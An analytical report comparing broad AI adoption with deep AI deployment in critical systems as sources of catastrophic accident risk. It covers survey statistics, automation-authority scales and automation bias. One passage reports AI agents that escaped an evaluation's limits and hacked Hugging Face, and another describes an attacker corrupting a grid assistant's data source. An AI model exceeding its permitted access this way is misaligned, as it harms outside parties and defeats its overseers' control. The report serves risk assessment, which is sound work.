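# Deep Deployment in Critical Systems and Broad AI Adoption as Sources of Catastrophic Accident Risk

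## The question and the terms needed to judge it

Countries use artificial intelligence (AI) in two broad ways. Firms and workers use it for writing, coding and customer service, and statistical agencies count how many of them do. Operators of power grids, banks, air defences and nuclear warning systems also use it, often out of public view, in work where an error could kill many people. Writers on AI risk disagree about which kind of use matters more for catastrophic accidents. Some expect the danger to grow with the share of the economy that uses AI, while others think it depends mostly on a small number of deployments in critical places, which are hard to see in economy-wide figures.

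Two imaginary countries illustrate the disagreement. In the first, half of all firms use AI for office work such as drafting letters, summarising meetings and sorting invoices, but nobody has knowingly given AI a role in a power station or a military command post. In the second, perhaps one firm in twenty uses AI, but the air force uses an AI system to filter signals from its missile-warning sensors and send duty officers the ones it classifies as possible attacks. Which country is more exposed to a catastrophic accident?

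The missile filter seems more dangerous, but the answer depends on details the description leaves out. A false warning of attack could reach a head of government who has minutes to respond, whereas office errors are mostly small, colleagues and customers catch many of them, and one firm's bad invoice seldom harms other firms. But if the duty officers also see the raw sensor data, and separate sensors have to confirm any attack, the filter may have very little influence. And if the office tools in the other country all run on one company's model, and the electricity suppliers have come to depend on it too, a single faulty update could hit them all at once.

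### Terms

A critical system is one whose failure could kill many people or stop services that a society depends on. Breadth of adoption is the share of firms, workers or tasks that use AI. Depth of deployment is how much authority AI holds in a critical system and how much harm its failure there could do. Authority means what the AI can bring about before a person has effectively checked it. The country with office AI has a breadth of 50%, counted by firms, and a depth close to zero, as far as anyone knows. The country with the missile filter has a breadth of 5%, and its depth could be slight or enormous depending on what the officers do with the filter's output.

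Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy or society over time, and breadth is how far it has spread at a given date. Deployment means putting an AI system to work where its output can change something outside a test. A single deployment can greatly increase depth in a day while barely changing breadth.

A catastrophic accident is an unintended event in which an AI system fails, or people relying on it make mistakes, and as a result many people die or a society loses an essential service for long enough to endanger lives. Whoever makes the comparison should define "many" as a number before looking at the evidence, because a threshold chosen afterwards tends to suit the conclusion. The threshold can be far below extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes recoverable disasters from three permanent outcomes (extinction, irreversible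 collapse and lasting loss of human control), and insists that anyone predicting a permanent outcome must also explain why recovery would fail. A mistaken missile strike on one city would count as a catastrophic accident without that explanation.

Accidents differ from misuse, in which somebody means to do harm and the AI may work exactly as its user wants. They also differ from gradual social harm, such as job losses, entrenched bias or the slow concentration of power, where no single event does the damage. Breadth of adoption may be a fair measure of gradual harm, because job losses plausibly rise with the share of work that AI takes over. The dispute is about whether it is also a fair measure of accident risk.

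The line between accidents and misalignment is less clear. In the debate described below, misalignment covers cases where a system does what its designers specified but the specification failed to capture what they wanted. Some writers don't count these cases as accidents, but including them is better for judging exposure. If a grid controller meets its cost target by cutting power to a hospital, the operator has had an accident, whether the engineers later blame the code or the target.

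### The case that slow uptake protects critical systems

The best-known argument for calm about AI is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which they regard as transformative. They argue against the view of AI as something like a separate species that may soon escape human control.

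The argument about accidents rests on the premise that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, and much less when laboratories develop it. On this view, deployment in high-consequence tasks is slow because complex models are hard to test for every condition they may meet. The evidence offered is a survey of decision tools, most of which still ran on decades-old statistics. Safety rules already cover most high-risk sectors whether or not a firm uses AI. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, for example, and aviation regulators have held AI to existing standards. Organisations also want to see a system perform reliably in less critical work before they use it for consequential tasks. Where a task needs superhuman speed, as parts of nuclear reactor control do, engineers build narrow automatic tools and people keep overall control.

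Incentives provide much of the remaining protection against accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where Waymo, which had the stronger safety record, pulled ahead of Cruise, which lost its licence. They expect no general race between countries to cut corners on safety, because the consequences of a civilian accident fall mainly on the country that allowed it. They compare this to nuclear power, where accidents provoked a local backlash that held the industry back in many countries.

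Describing the situation in 2025, they wrote that "we have not seen examples of rapid AI adoption in consequential tasks". This claim is about speed, so it leaves room for slow adoption in consequential tasks and for a few early deployments that a general trend would not reveal. They also allow for exceptions to their optimism, such as a deployer so large that its going out of business after a disaster would be little comfort to anyone else. Their example is an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a huge scale. They reply that such concentration of power is a bigger problem than the accident itself, and that policy should favour decentralisation. Their example still implies that one deployment can outweigh a great many others.

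The largest limit on the argument is that Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI, because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics that need deeper study. Much of their reassurance depends on conditions that are weak or absent in a missile-warning centre. An air force has no customers to lose, outsiders may not learn of its near misses, civilian regulators have little say over its equipment, and the people who die in an accident may live in another country. These differences don't prove that armed forces are careless, and some have very demanding safety practices. But Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that AI in nuclear warning is safe, so citing the essay as evidence that it is goes beyond their argument.

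### What the authors have since revised

Neither the claim about slow adoption nor the military exclusion has changed much. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to the essay in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter they had renamed after it. They repeat that benefits and risks materialise when AI is deployed. They also warn that figures for AI use in risky professions can mislead, because most tasks in those professions are mundane. A doctor who counts as an AI user may only be having dictated notes transcribed. The warning is reasonable, and it also applies to low figures, which can hide a dangerous deployment.

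A more substantial revision came in September 2026, after hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) gained internet access during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* concedes that the earlier argument paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, placed too much confidence in companies to take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly capabilities could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. The paper does not withdraw the claim about adoption in consequential tasks, and it maintains that many of the view's distinctive claims have held up. But the admission about precautions weakens the case for calm, which relied partly on deployers having good reason to be careful.

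The evaluation incident also challenges the premise that risk begins at deployment, because the agents did harm outside the company while under test. An assessor can keep the premise by counting a system as deployed whenever it can affect the outside world, whatever its owner calls the activity. An evaluation with a route to the internet would then count as deployment.

The same essay lists military AI's risks, alongside biological ones, as needing investment in defences, but its three parts cover controlling agents, cybersecurity and its authors' changed views. As of early September 2026, *at a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their most important essays, included no piece devoted to military AI, though they had also called it an area of concern in 2025. The exclusion therefore remains, in practice, a gap in their framework.

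### The case that a few positions carry most of the harm

The strongest form of the rival claim could hold even if AI took thirty years to spread through the economy and reached the regulated sectors last. A country's exposure to accidents is the sum of its exposure from each deployment, so if two or three deployments could do far more harm than all the rest together, average adoption is a poor guide to the total. One AI filter in a warning centre might matter more than fifty thousand AI office assistants, and a survey of firms would miss it. The claim requires at least one operator of a critical system to give real authority to AI whose errors nobody yet understands well, but it does not require superintelligence or a surge in adoption.

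For accident risk, who adopts AI can matter more than how many adopt it, though published versions of this idea tend to mix it with others. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, replied in 2025 to an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, contends that the essay looked at the most cautious adopters, whereas the most aggressive ones set the pace, and that adoption by AI laboratories, government and the military matters most. As a sign of military interest, the group cites $800 million in US Defense Department contracts with four AI companies, while admitting that it does not know the details. The existence of these contracts does not show how much authority the AI systems will hold. The group watches laboratories mainly because AI might rapidly improve itself there, which is a different worry from accidents in critical systems.

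Slow adoption limits exposure to AI accidents while it lasts, because a system cannot fail in a control room where nobody has installed it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, largely accepts that institutions absorb AI slowly, but it goes too far for accidents when it treats this as a fact about institutions that reveals nothing about the technology. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) addresses accidents more directly. It singles out military decision-making, where AI systems may act faster than people can understand or supervise, and where errors could lead to escalation that neither side wants. This is a reason to examine military decision-making first, though the paper does not show how often such errors occur.

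A reported case from spring 2026 suggests that a few AI users might be enough to cause a catastrophic accident. Simon Thorne's *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust too much* relays a CNN investigation into an incident during the war with Iran. A US special operations analyst asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot drew on open and classified material and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when an official looked more closely and found the mistake. One of CNN's sources said the report had "almost started a war".

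The account rests on a news investigation, and nobody can know what a boarding would have led to. It gives each side some support. The chatbot had no formal power to order anything, and a human check worked, as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope. But the check came late, after one person's error had passed through an ordinary reporting channel and set forces in motion. Counting AI users in the US military would not have given any warning of the incident.

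The case also makes breadth and depth harder to separate. General-purpose chatbots are easy to start using, and as more people get used to them, more of those people will work near critical decisions. Breadth can also create danger because, as Sienicki and Sienicki observe, failures may become correlated when essential institutions share models or infrastructure. An assessor who accepts the rival claim should therefore still look at adoption figures and, when they are high, ask who the users are and what they have in common.

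### Where the two views part

Both sides accept that AI can cause an accident only if it is in use somewhere and has some power to affect events. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published in the magazine Asterisk, sets out a version of this view that both camps signed. The signatories, whose forecasts differ widely, agree that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good. They also agree that current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems, a form of deep deployment whose extreme cases include nuclear weapons. They all think it possible that even by 2029 AI will not be reliable enough for high-assurance settings, where a rare failure is unacceptable.

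People who agree on what operators should do can still disagree about what operators will do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect rules, testing and liability to keep unreliable AI away from most consequential civilian tasks. Defenders of the rival claim expect enough exceptions in dangerous places to account for most of the risk. Who is right depends on whether the safeguards cover the few positions where failure would be worst, and whether AI can get into those positions by bypassing the safeguards. These are factual questions, and the answers may well differ between a hospital, a stock exchange and a missile-warning centre.

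For a given country, sector or system, an assessor can take the questions in this order:

1. What do the available adoption figures count, and do they cover the critical system at all?
2. What can the AI bring about there before a person has effectively checked it?
3. If it fails, how far would the failure spread, and would other systems fail with it because they share a model, a supplier or a data source?
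4. What has happened in this domain when automation or its operators went wrong, including the near misses?
5. Could AI already have arrived without anyone deciding to deploy it, through a software update, a contractor or an employee's own chatbot?
6. Does the sector really adopt AI late, and does that hold for its most dangerous functions as well as for its average?
7. What is the country's consequence-weighted exposure, the count of AI deployments in which each is weighted by its chance of failing and the harm that would follow?

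## What AI adoption statistics count and what they leave out

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three surveys of AI use in the United States at the end of 2025. One found that about 18% of firms used AI, another that about 41% of workers used generative AI (software that produces text, images or code) in their jobs, and the third that about 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. All three figures can be right because they count different things. Using them to judge a critical system requires knowing what a "yes" means in each survey and whether the system's operator could have been in the sample.

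### What the main measures count

The 18% comes from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks firms whether they used AI in the past two weeks. The figure is a share of firms, so a bakery with three staff counts as much as a bank with 50,000. The sample holds about 1.2 million businesses in six panels, and each panel reports every 12 weeks for a year, according to the bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the overall rate of AI use at 19.8% in the period ending 3 May 2026.

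The 41% comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, a survey of whether individuals use generative AI for work. It counts somebody who opens a chatbot once a month the same as somebody who works with one all day, though only 12% of workers had used generative AI every day in the previous week. In a mid-2025 Gallup survey, which Allen also cites, 8% of workers used AI daily.

The 78% figure comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which asks senior leaders about their firms and weights each firm by its number of employees. If a company with 10,000 employees uses AI only in its legal department, all 10,000 count toward the total. Allen therefore treats the figure as an upper bound on how many people have access to AI tools at work. The same survey's figure for large language models alone, the technology behind chatbots, is 54%.

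Some companies measure AI adoption by counting payments instead of running surveys. Ramp, which provides corporate cards, publishes an index of how many of its business customers pay for AI products. A payment is firmer evidence than a survey answer, but the index covers only Ramp's customers. It also misses free accounts and AI included in software a firm already buys.

AI companies have records of how people use their products. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT in established firms across many industries, breaks down active use by job function, seniority, task, and how intensively each group uses the product. This is much more detailed than a company's yes-or-no answer about whether it uses AI, but it covers only one product and doesn't track what people do with the answers they get. If an engineer at a power company asks ChatGPT about relay settings, OpenAI's logs may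 contain the question, but they won't show whether anyone then changed a relay.

### The Census survey under different words and weights

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". It chose the narrow wording to capture significant uses and leave out small ones such as drafting emails. The share of businesses answering yes rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to EIG, a US policy institute.

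The bureau then interviewed respondents and found a problem with the question. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the findings. Some respondents had answered no because they didn't think of their business as a producer of goods or services. Others had answered no but then described using AI for hiring, accounting or research, or through tools that came with their existing software. On 17 November 2025 the bureau switched to asking about AI "in any of its business functions".

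Reported adoption jumped when the Census Bureau changed its definition. Allen puts the gap between the old and new series at 7.5 percentage points, or 159%, in manufacturing, which implies a rise from roughly 5% of manufacturers to 12%. In professional services the gap was 10.6 points. Poleg, who tracks the series on a public data page, attributes the jump to the new definition rather than to new use. The change also broke the bureau's trend line, and Ramp spoke to a Census economist who had opposed it for that reason. The official rate rose sharply within weeks without any factory or power station becoming more dangerous.

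Weighting firms by their number of employees changes the measured adoption rate nearly as much. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, analysed extra AI questions that the bureau had added to the survey. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in a business function, but the figure was 32% with this weighting.

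Leaving aside corrections for who responds, both numbers come from one formula. Give each firm $i$ a weight $w_i$, and let $x_i$ be 1 if the firm uses AI and 0 if it does not. The adoption rate is

$$A = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Setting every $w_i$ to 1 gives the 18%. Setting $w_i$ to the firm's number of employees gives the 32%.

The two answers differ so much because most firms are small but most jobs are in larger firms. By Allen's figures, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of US firms but hold about 27% of jobs, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms and hold 56.2% of jobs. In spring 2026 about 37% of firms in that largest group used AI. Those AI users add about a third of a percentage point to the adoption rate if every firm counts equally (0.9% × 37%), but about 21 points if firms are weighted by their number of jobs (56.2% × 37%). This calculation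 is rough because the inputs come from slightly different dates, but it shows that AI use by large organisations has little effect on a rate that counts every firm equally.

| What the figure counts | Who answers | Period | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who used generative AI at work every day in the previous week | Workers | Nov 2025 | 12% | Allen |
| Firms that use AI in a business function | Firms | Nov 2025 – Jan 2026 | 18% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
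| The same, with firms weighted by employment | Firms | Nov 2025 – Jan 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Workers who use generative AI at work | Workers | Nov 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| Share of the labour force at firms that use large language models | Executives | Nov 2025 | 54% | Allen |
| Share of the labour force at firms that use any AI | Executives | Nov 2025 | 78% | Allen |

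Weighting by employment raises the Census figure from 18% to 32%, which closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap with the executives' 78%. The rest probably comes from how each survey words its questions, which firms take part and who answers for them. Allen, writing about a month before the employment-weighted figure appeared, suggests that sampling differences and heavier use in large firms together account for a considerable share of the gap. Allen also raises the possibility that senior leaders now feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

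Nonresponse adds more uncertainty. In late 2025 the Census Bureau received about 20,000 responses per survey from panels of about 200,000 firms. About 10–11% of those respondents did not know whether their firm used AI. The bureau adjusts for nonresponse, but according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, it does not edit the answers, so a mistaken "no" stays in the data.

These weaknesses affect how well surveys measure the breadth of adoption. For critical systems, the larger problem is that none of the weights in use reflects possible harm. Suppose 180 of 1,000 organisations use AI, and the company that runs the electricity grid becomes the 181st by putting an AI system in its control room. By number of organisations, adoption rises from 18.0% to 18.1%. If the weights instead reflected how much harm a failure could do, with 10,000 for the grid operator and 1 for every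 other organisation, the rate would rise from under 2% to about 93%. The figure of 10,000 is invented, and a defensible one would be hard to find, but counting firms equally also assigns the grid operator a weight, of 1.

Even with good harm weights, $x_i$ would still be only a yes or a no. A grid operator that writes press releases with AI and one that lets AI switch power lines both enter the formula as 1. The Census supplement gives more detail about how AI is used than most surveys do, because the bureau asked about 15 business functions. Adopters most often named sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%), and 57% of adopters used AI in three functions or fewer. The most common uses of generative AI in workers' own tasks were writing, document analysis and searching for information.

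That is good evidence about the typical American firm, and it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that most AI use is mundane. It is much weaker evidence about unusual firms, because the listed functions are the departments of an ordinary company, and "IT" could cover anything from a help desk to software that a whole region's hospitals depend on. In the working paper, 66% of users relied on AI solely to augment tasks, but augmentation can still be dangerous. A US analyst's chatbot misidentified a ship's cargo, and the error nearly led to the ship being boarded.

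### Government and the armed forces

The Census Bureau describes its data as representative of all employer businesses in the US economy, excluding farms. The bureau's release names no other exclusions, but government departments and the armed forces are not businesses, so it is fairly safe to infer that the survey leaves out missile-warning centres and government agencies that run air traffic control. Most of the largest potential accidents in the dispute over broad adoption and deep deployment are therefore in organisations that America's main adoption statistic was not meant to cover.

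The survey covers private companies that run critical systems, so investor-owned utilities, banks and defence contractors can all appear in the sample. However, their answers may reveal very little about where they use AI. A contractor that writes software for warning sensors might answer yes because its marketing team uses a chatbot, and it would give the same answer if the AI were in the sensors.

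Surveys of workers can in principle include civil servants, because they sample people rather than employers, but they could not detect the deployment of AI in a warning centre. If the centre employed 500 people and all of them began using AI, the national rate would rise by about 0.0003 of a percentage point, given a US workforce of roughly 170 million. Payment indices and usage records also miss such deployments, because an index of corporate-card customers does not include an air force, and an AI company has no log of a model that runs on a closed military network.

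A government therefore can't tell from an adoption rate, whether 20% or 80%, how much AI is used in nuclear warning, or whether any is. It would have to find out from its own inventories and procurement records, or from the officers who run the systems.

### A survey that records importance and autonomy

Britain's financial regulators have come closer to asking what an assessor needs to know. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the fourth in a series, covers how much autonomy firms have given AI agents. It also includes ratings of how material each AI system is, meaning roughly how much the firm depends on it.

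Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), a legal briefing, reports that 86% of 196 survey respondents use AI. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, but mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes in *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) that fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments. That figure covers only AI agents, not the conventional trading programs that have executed orders without human approval for decades.

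*Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that firms rated about 7% of their AI systems as high-materiality, down from 16% in 2024, yet the number of such systems rose. The total number of reported systems must therefore have more than doubled, with most of the growth in systems that firms consider less important. The number of high-materiality systems is a better guide to the exposure of British finance than their share, which suggests that exposure fell, or the total number of systems, which suggests that it more than doubled.

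Those systems are also concentrated in a few firms. The top ten respondents held 43% of all reported AI systems and 62% of the high-materiality ones, while almost half of respondents reported ten systems or fewer. On these figures, about one in ten of the top firms' systems is high-materiality, compared with about one in twenty elsewhere. A supervisor could examine most of the high-materiality systems in the survey by inspecting ten firms. This is roughly what we would expect under the rival claim about a few positions, at least within this sample.

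Firms also understand many of these important systems poorly. Outside suppliers provide 39% of all reported AI systems but 53% of the high-materiality ones, up from 35% in 2024. While 77% of respondents reported deep knowledge of systems they had built themselves, 24% did so for third-party systems, and most relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. Firms may therefore have based some of their answers about importance and autonomy on what suppliers told them.

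The regulators issued an open invitation, and Berchem (2026), in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, encouraged all firms to respond by 31 July 2026, so firms with AI projects to talk about may have been more likely to take part. The previous edition had 118 respondents, 75% of whom used AI, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. Both the questions and the sample changed between editions, so the rise to 86% does not measure how fast the sector adopted AI. As Legal 500 warns, the results describe the participating firms and not British finance as a whole. The 2% figure is particularly fragile, because one more firm with a broadly autonomous agent would have made it 3%.

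Self-rating causes a subtler problem, because two banks may rate the importance of the same fraud filter differently, and a firm naturally thinks first about its own business. A payment-screening tool might contribute little to a bank's profits, but if it blocked customers' cards for a week, it could leave millions of people unable to buy food. The same caution applies to the UK government's general survey, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), which also covers how important AI tools are to the businesses that use them.

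"Agent" has no settled definition either. HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%* reports that only 13% of Hong Kong financial institutions in a 2026 study had deployed agentic AI, while another 56% planned to. British firms may be ahead, but the sixfold gap between the two financial centres is probably also partly due to differences in what firms could count as an agent in each survey and in which firms responded.

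The autonomy figure doesn't measure reach either. Two firms with broadly autonomous agents could be small brokers or two of the largest banks in the country, and an agent with broad autonomy over meeting schedules is safer than one with narrow authority over payments. Despite the low figure, the Bank of England warned in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), a month after publishing the survey, that advances in AI agents and open-weight models (models that anyone can download) were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability.

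Despite these faults, the British survey is more useful for judging accident risk than a larger, more representative survey that asks only whether firms use AI. Other regulators could copy its questions, but require every operator above a certain size to answer and also ask about harm to the public, not just importance to the firm.

### Do adoption figures understate the danger?

The Census survey leaves out the armed forces and does not measure possible harm, so its adoption figures are not estimates of danger. Adoption statistics can, however, understate how widely AI is used. The old Census question understated how many firms used AI, and employees who use chatbots without telling their employer may still cause some undercounting, though Allen doubts that they still explain much of the difference between surveys.

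AI adoption figures do not measure exposure in critical systems. Saying that they understate this exposure is inaccurate, because it implies that they contain an estimate of it that is too low.

The adoption rate leads to error only when somebody uses it to estimate how many critical systems give AI real authority. Suppose a country has 100 critical systems and an adoption rate of 20%, and an official guesses that AI holds real authority in about 20 of them. The true number might be three if critical operators are more cautious than the average firm, or 40 if they have moved faster, perhaps because an air force wants quicker warnings. The official cannot tell from the adoption rate whether the guess is too high or too low.

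Finance shows that a sector can adopt AI widely without making broad use of autonomous agents. In the United States, 33.9% of finance and insurance firms used AI in spring 2026, compared with 19.8% of firms nationally, so the national rate would have been too low an estimate for the sector. In the British survey, 86% used AI but only 2% reported broadly autonomous agents, so treating adoption as a sign of autonomy would have greatly overestimated it. Neither result carries over to electricity grids or armed forces, which have different rules and different reasons to adopt AI. A single year's figures also cannot show whether a sector is catching up or falling further behind.

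For the same reason, adoption figures can't be said to overstate the danger. Most recorded AI use is office work, so national rates do exaggerate how much could go wrong in the average deployment, but they can't overestimate the danger from exceptional deployments because they include no estimate of it.

Adoption figures are modestly useful for assessing accident risk, because wide use of AI can spread into critical work. When adoption jumps in a sector that runs critical systems, an assessor has good reason to ask operators which critical functions now involve AI and how much authority it has in each.

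## How to grade the authority an AI system holds

The authority an AI system holds can range from advisory to closed-loop control. An advisory tool informs or recommends, while a person decides and acts. A closed-loop system senses, decides and acts repeatedly with no human step in between. Many systems fall somewhere in the middle. Control room operators will often say that a person makes the final decision, but that can mean anything from giving a careful second opinion to clicking a button.

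### Three scales

The best-known scale has ten levels and comes from research on underwater robots. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely control vehicles and mechanical arms on the seabed, and how that changes with the degree of automation. Later writers adapted the scale to other machines. The version below follows *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, with the levels numbered from low to high.

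| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
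| 10 | Acts with no human intervention |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for accident risk, because an operator who is busy or asleep stops the action by default at level 5 but lets it go ahead at level 6. The FAA advises designers to go no further than level 4 for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk.

A single number can't show that a system does nearly all of one job and none of another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore split the work into four functions that an assessor can grade separately: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the action. The imaginary air force's missile-warning filter would score high on acquiring and analysing information, low on deciding, and at the bottom on acting. But if the filter discards a signal, the duty officer never sees it and can't challenge the filter's assessment. A system can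 therefore hold a lot of authority even if it scores low on deciding and acting.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power, has a scale designed for AI. The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, which covers 2023 to 2027, sets out five levels that the agency calls notional:

- Level 0: the plant uses no AI.
- Level 1: AI helps with optimisation, guidance or business processes that would not affect the plant's safety, security or control.
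- Level 2: AI makes recommendations that could affect safety, and a person vets them and carries them out.
- Level 3: AI decides and acts on matters that could affect safety, under human oversight.
- Level 4: AI does so without relying on human intervention or oversight.

This scale combines the person's role and the possible harm in a single rating. AI that paid a plant's invoices with no human involvement would still be at level 1. Combining them suits a regulator deciding what to scrutinize, but an assessor comparing sectors should record authority and possible harm separately.

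The scale also leaves out machines that hold authority without using AI. The NRC distinguishes automation, which follows rules that people wrote in advance, from autonomy, where training on data determines both when a system acts and what it does. A reactor protection system acts by itself when a measurement crosses a set limit. Because it uses no AI, it would be at level 0 on the NRC's scale but near the top of Sheridan and Verplank's.

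### Google's cooling system, graded twice

In 2016 Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the fans, ventilation and other cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Managers decided whether to follow the recommendations, and the energy used for cooling fell by around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). As a further safeguard, neural networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to make sure a change would keep the building within its operating limits, according to MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers cool*.

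Google removed the managers' approval step in 2018, as Gamble and Gao (2018) announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Every five minutes, the new system takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and chooses the combination that uses the least energy within a set of safety constraints. The data centre's local control system then verifies the chosen actions, according to the technology news site ITWeb. Operators supervise and can switch from AI control to conventional rules at any time. ITOps Times reports that the system has eight safety mechanisms.

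Google did not publish grades on these scales, so the ones below are estimates. The NRC's levels apply only by analogy.

| | Recommendations (2016) | Direct control (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | About level 4 | About level 7 |
| Four functions | AI acquires and analyses information and suggests a decision; people decide and act | AI does all four, within limits that people set |
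| NRC | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| Main constraints | Managers' approval; forecasts of temperature and pressure | Safety constraints on the AI's choices; verification by the local control system; supervision and human override |

Packt Hub reports that the change came about because following the recommendations took too much operator effort and supervision. Other operators will feel the same pressure to change, since a human check takes staff time every day and may catch a serious error only once in several years.

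Under the system's direct control, the energy improvement grew from 12% to around 30% over nine months as the system gathered more training data. By the end it was presumably making different choices, although its formal level of authority had not changed. An assessor should therefore date each grade and grade the system again after retraining.

Google also had an easier problem than many operators of critical systems. Its engineers could define safe temperatures in advance, check them automatically, and return to older controls. Nobody can write an equally simple rule for deciding whether a radar track is an airliner or a bomber.

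### Whether the human check is real

A system's formal authority is what its design and the rules allow it to do, and its effective authority is what it can do in practice. All three scales mostly record formal authority. The 2% of British financial firms that reported agents with broad autonomy were also mostly reporting formal authority. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, accept that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

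*SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), gives a hypothetical example of the gap between an AI system's formal authority and its actual influence. The operator of an electricity transmission network uses a supplier's AI assistant, which recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. An employee who is short of time, tired of alerts and lacks information may accept the recommendation because it looks consistent with procedure. In the example, an attacker has corrupted one of the assistant's sources, but an out-of-date network diagram could have the same effect by accident. The assistant is formally at level 4 of 10, yet its error affects the grid almost as directly as if it had operated the switch itself.

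A human check on an AI system works only if the person has enough time, information that does not come from the AI, and the power to refuse. Time is the easiest to test. Let $T_d$ be the time until the decision is due, and $T_v$ the time a competent person needs to verify the recommendation. If $T_v$ is longer than $T_d$, the person cannot finish the check in time. For example, if a decision is due in 60 seconds and verification takes 5 minutes, the person can finish only a fifth of the check, so the tool is advisory in name only.

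High volume can defeat a check even when each decision allows plenty of time. If $n$ reviewers each need $T_v$ minutes per check and $r$ recommendations arrive per hour, the largest share they can verify is

$$\min\left(1, \frac{60n}{rT_v}\right)$$

Three reviewers who each need 5 minutes per check can make 36 checks an hour. If 120 recommendations arrive in that hour, at least 70% must wait or go through unchecked. The same arithmetic applies to officers reviewing targets that an AI system has suggested.

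A reviewer who sees only the AI's summary needs the raw readings or a separate source, and more time won't make up for lacking them. The separate source should preferably be one that would not fail for the same reason, because two displays fed by one faulty sensor will agree with each other.

The power to refuse can disappear without any change in the rules. Suppose an operator has to justify every refusal in writing but can accept with one click, or has a manager who treats refusals as delays. The operator still has the formal right to say no, and will probably use it less. Governments have left a similar gap over nuclear launch. They broadly agree on human control, but *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) points out that they lack a shared definition of it.

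### Experiments on automation bias

People with enough time and information to check a machine's output may still accept it without adequate checking, a tendency called automation bias. The FAA divides the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it, and errors of commission, where a person follows bad advice without cross-checking or despite contrary evidence.

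Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, produced both kinds of error in a simulated flight task. Some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid, and others had only the instruments, which were always right. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring. They missed events that it failed to announce, and they followed its wrong advice even though the instruments contradicted it.

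Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a simple military task, identifying aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants received advice from an AI system in some conditions and from a human analyst in others. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. Task difficulty, participants' self-confidence and the description of the aid also affected the results.

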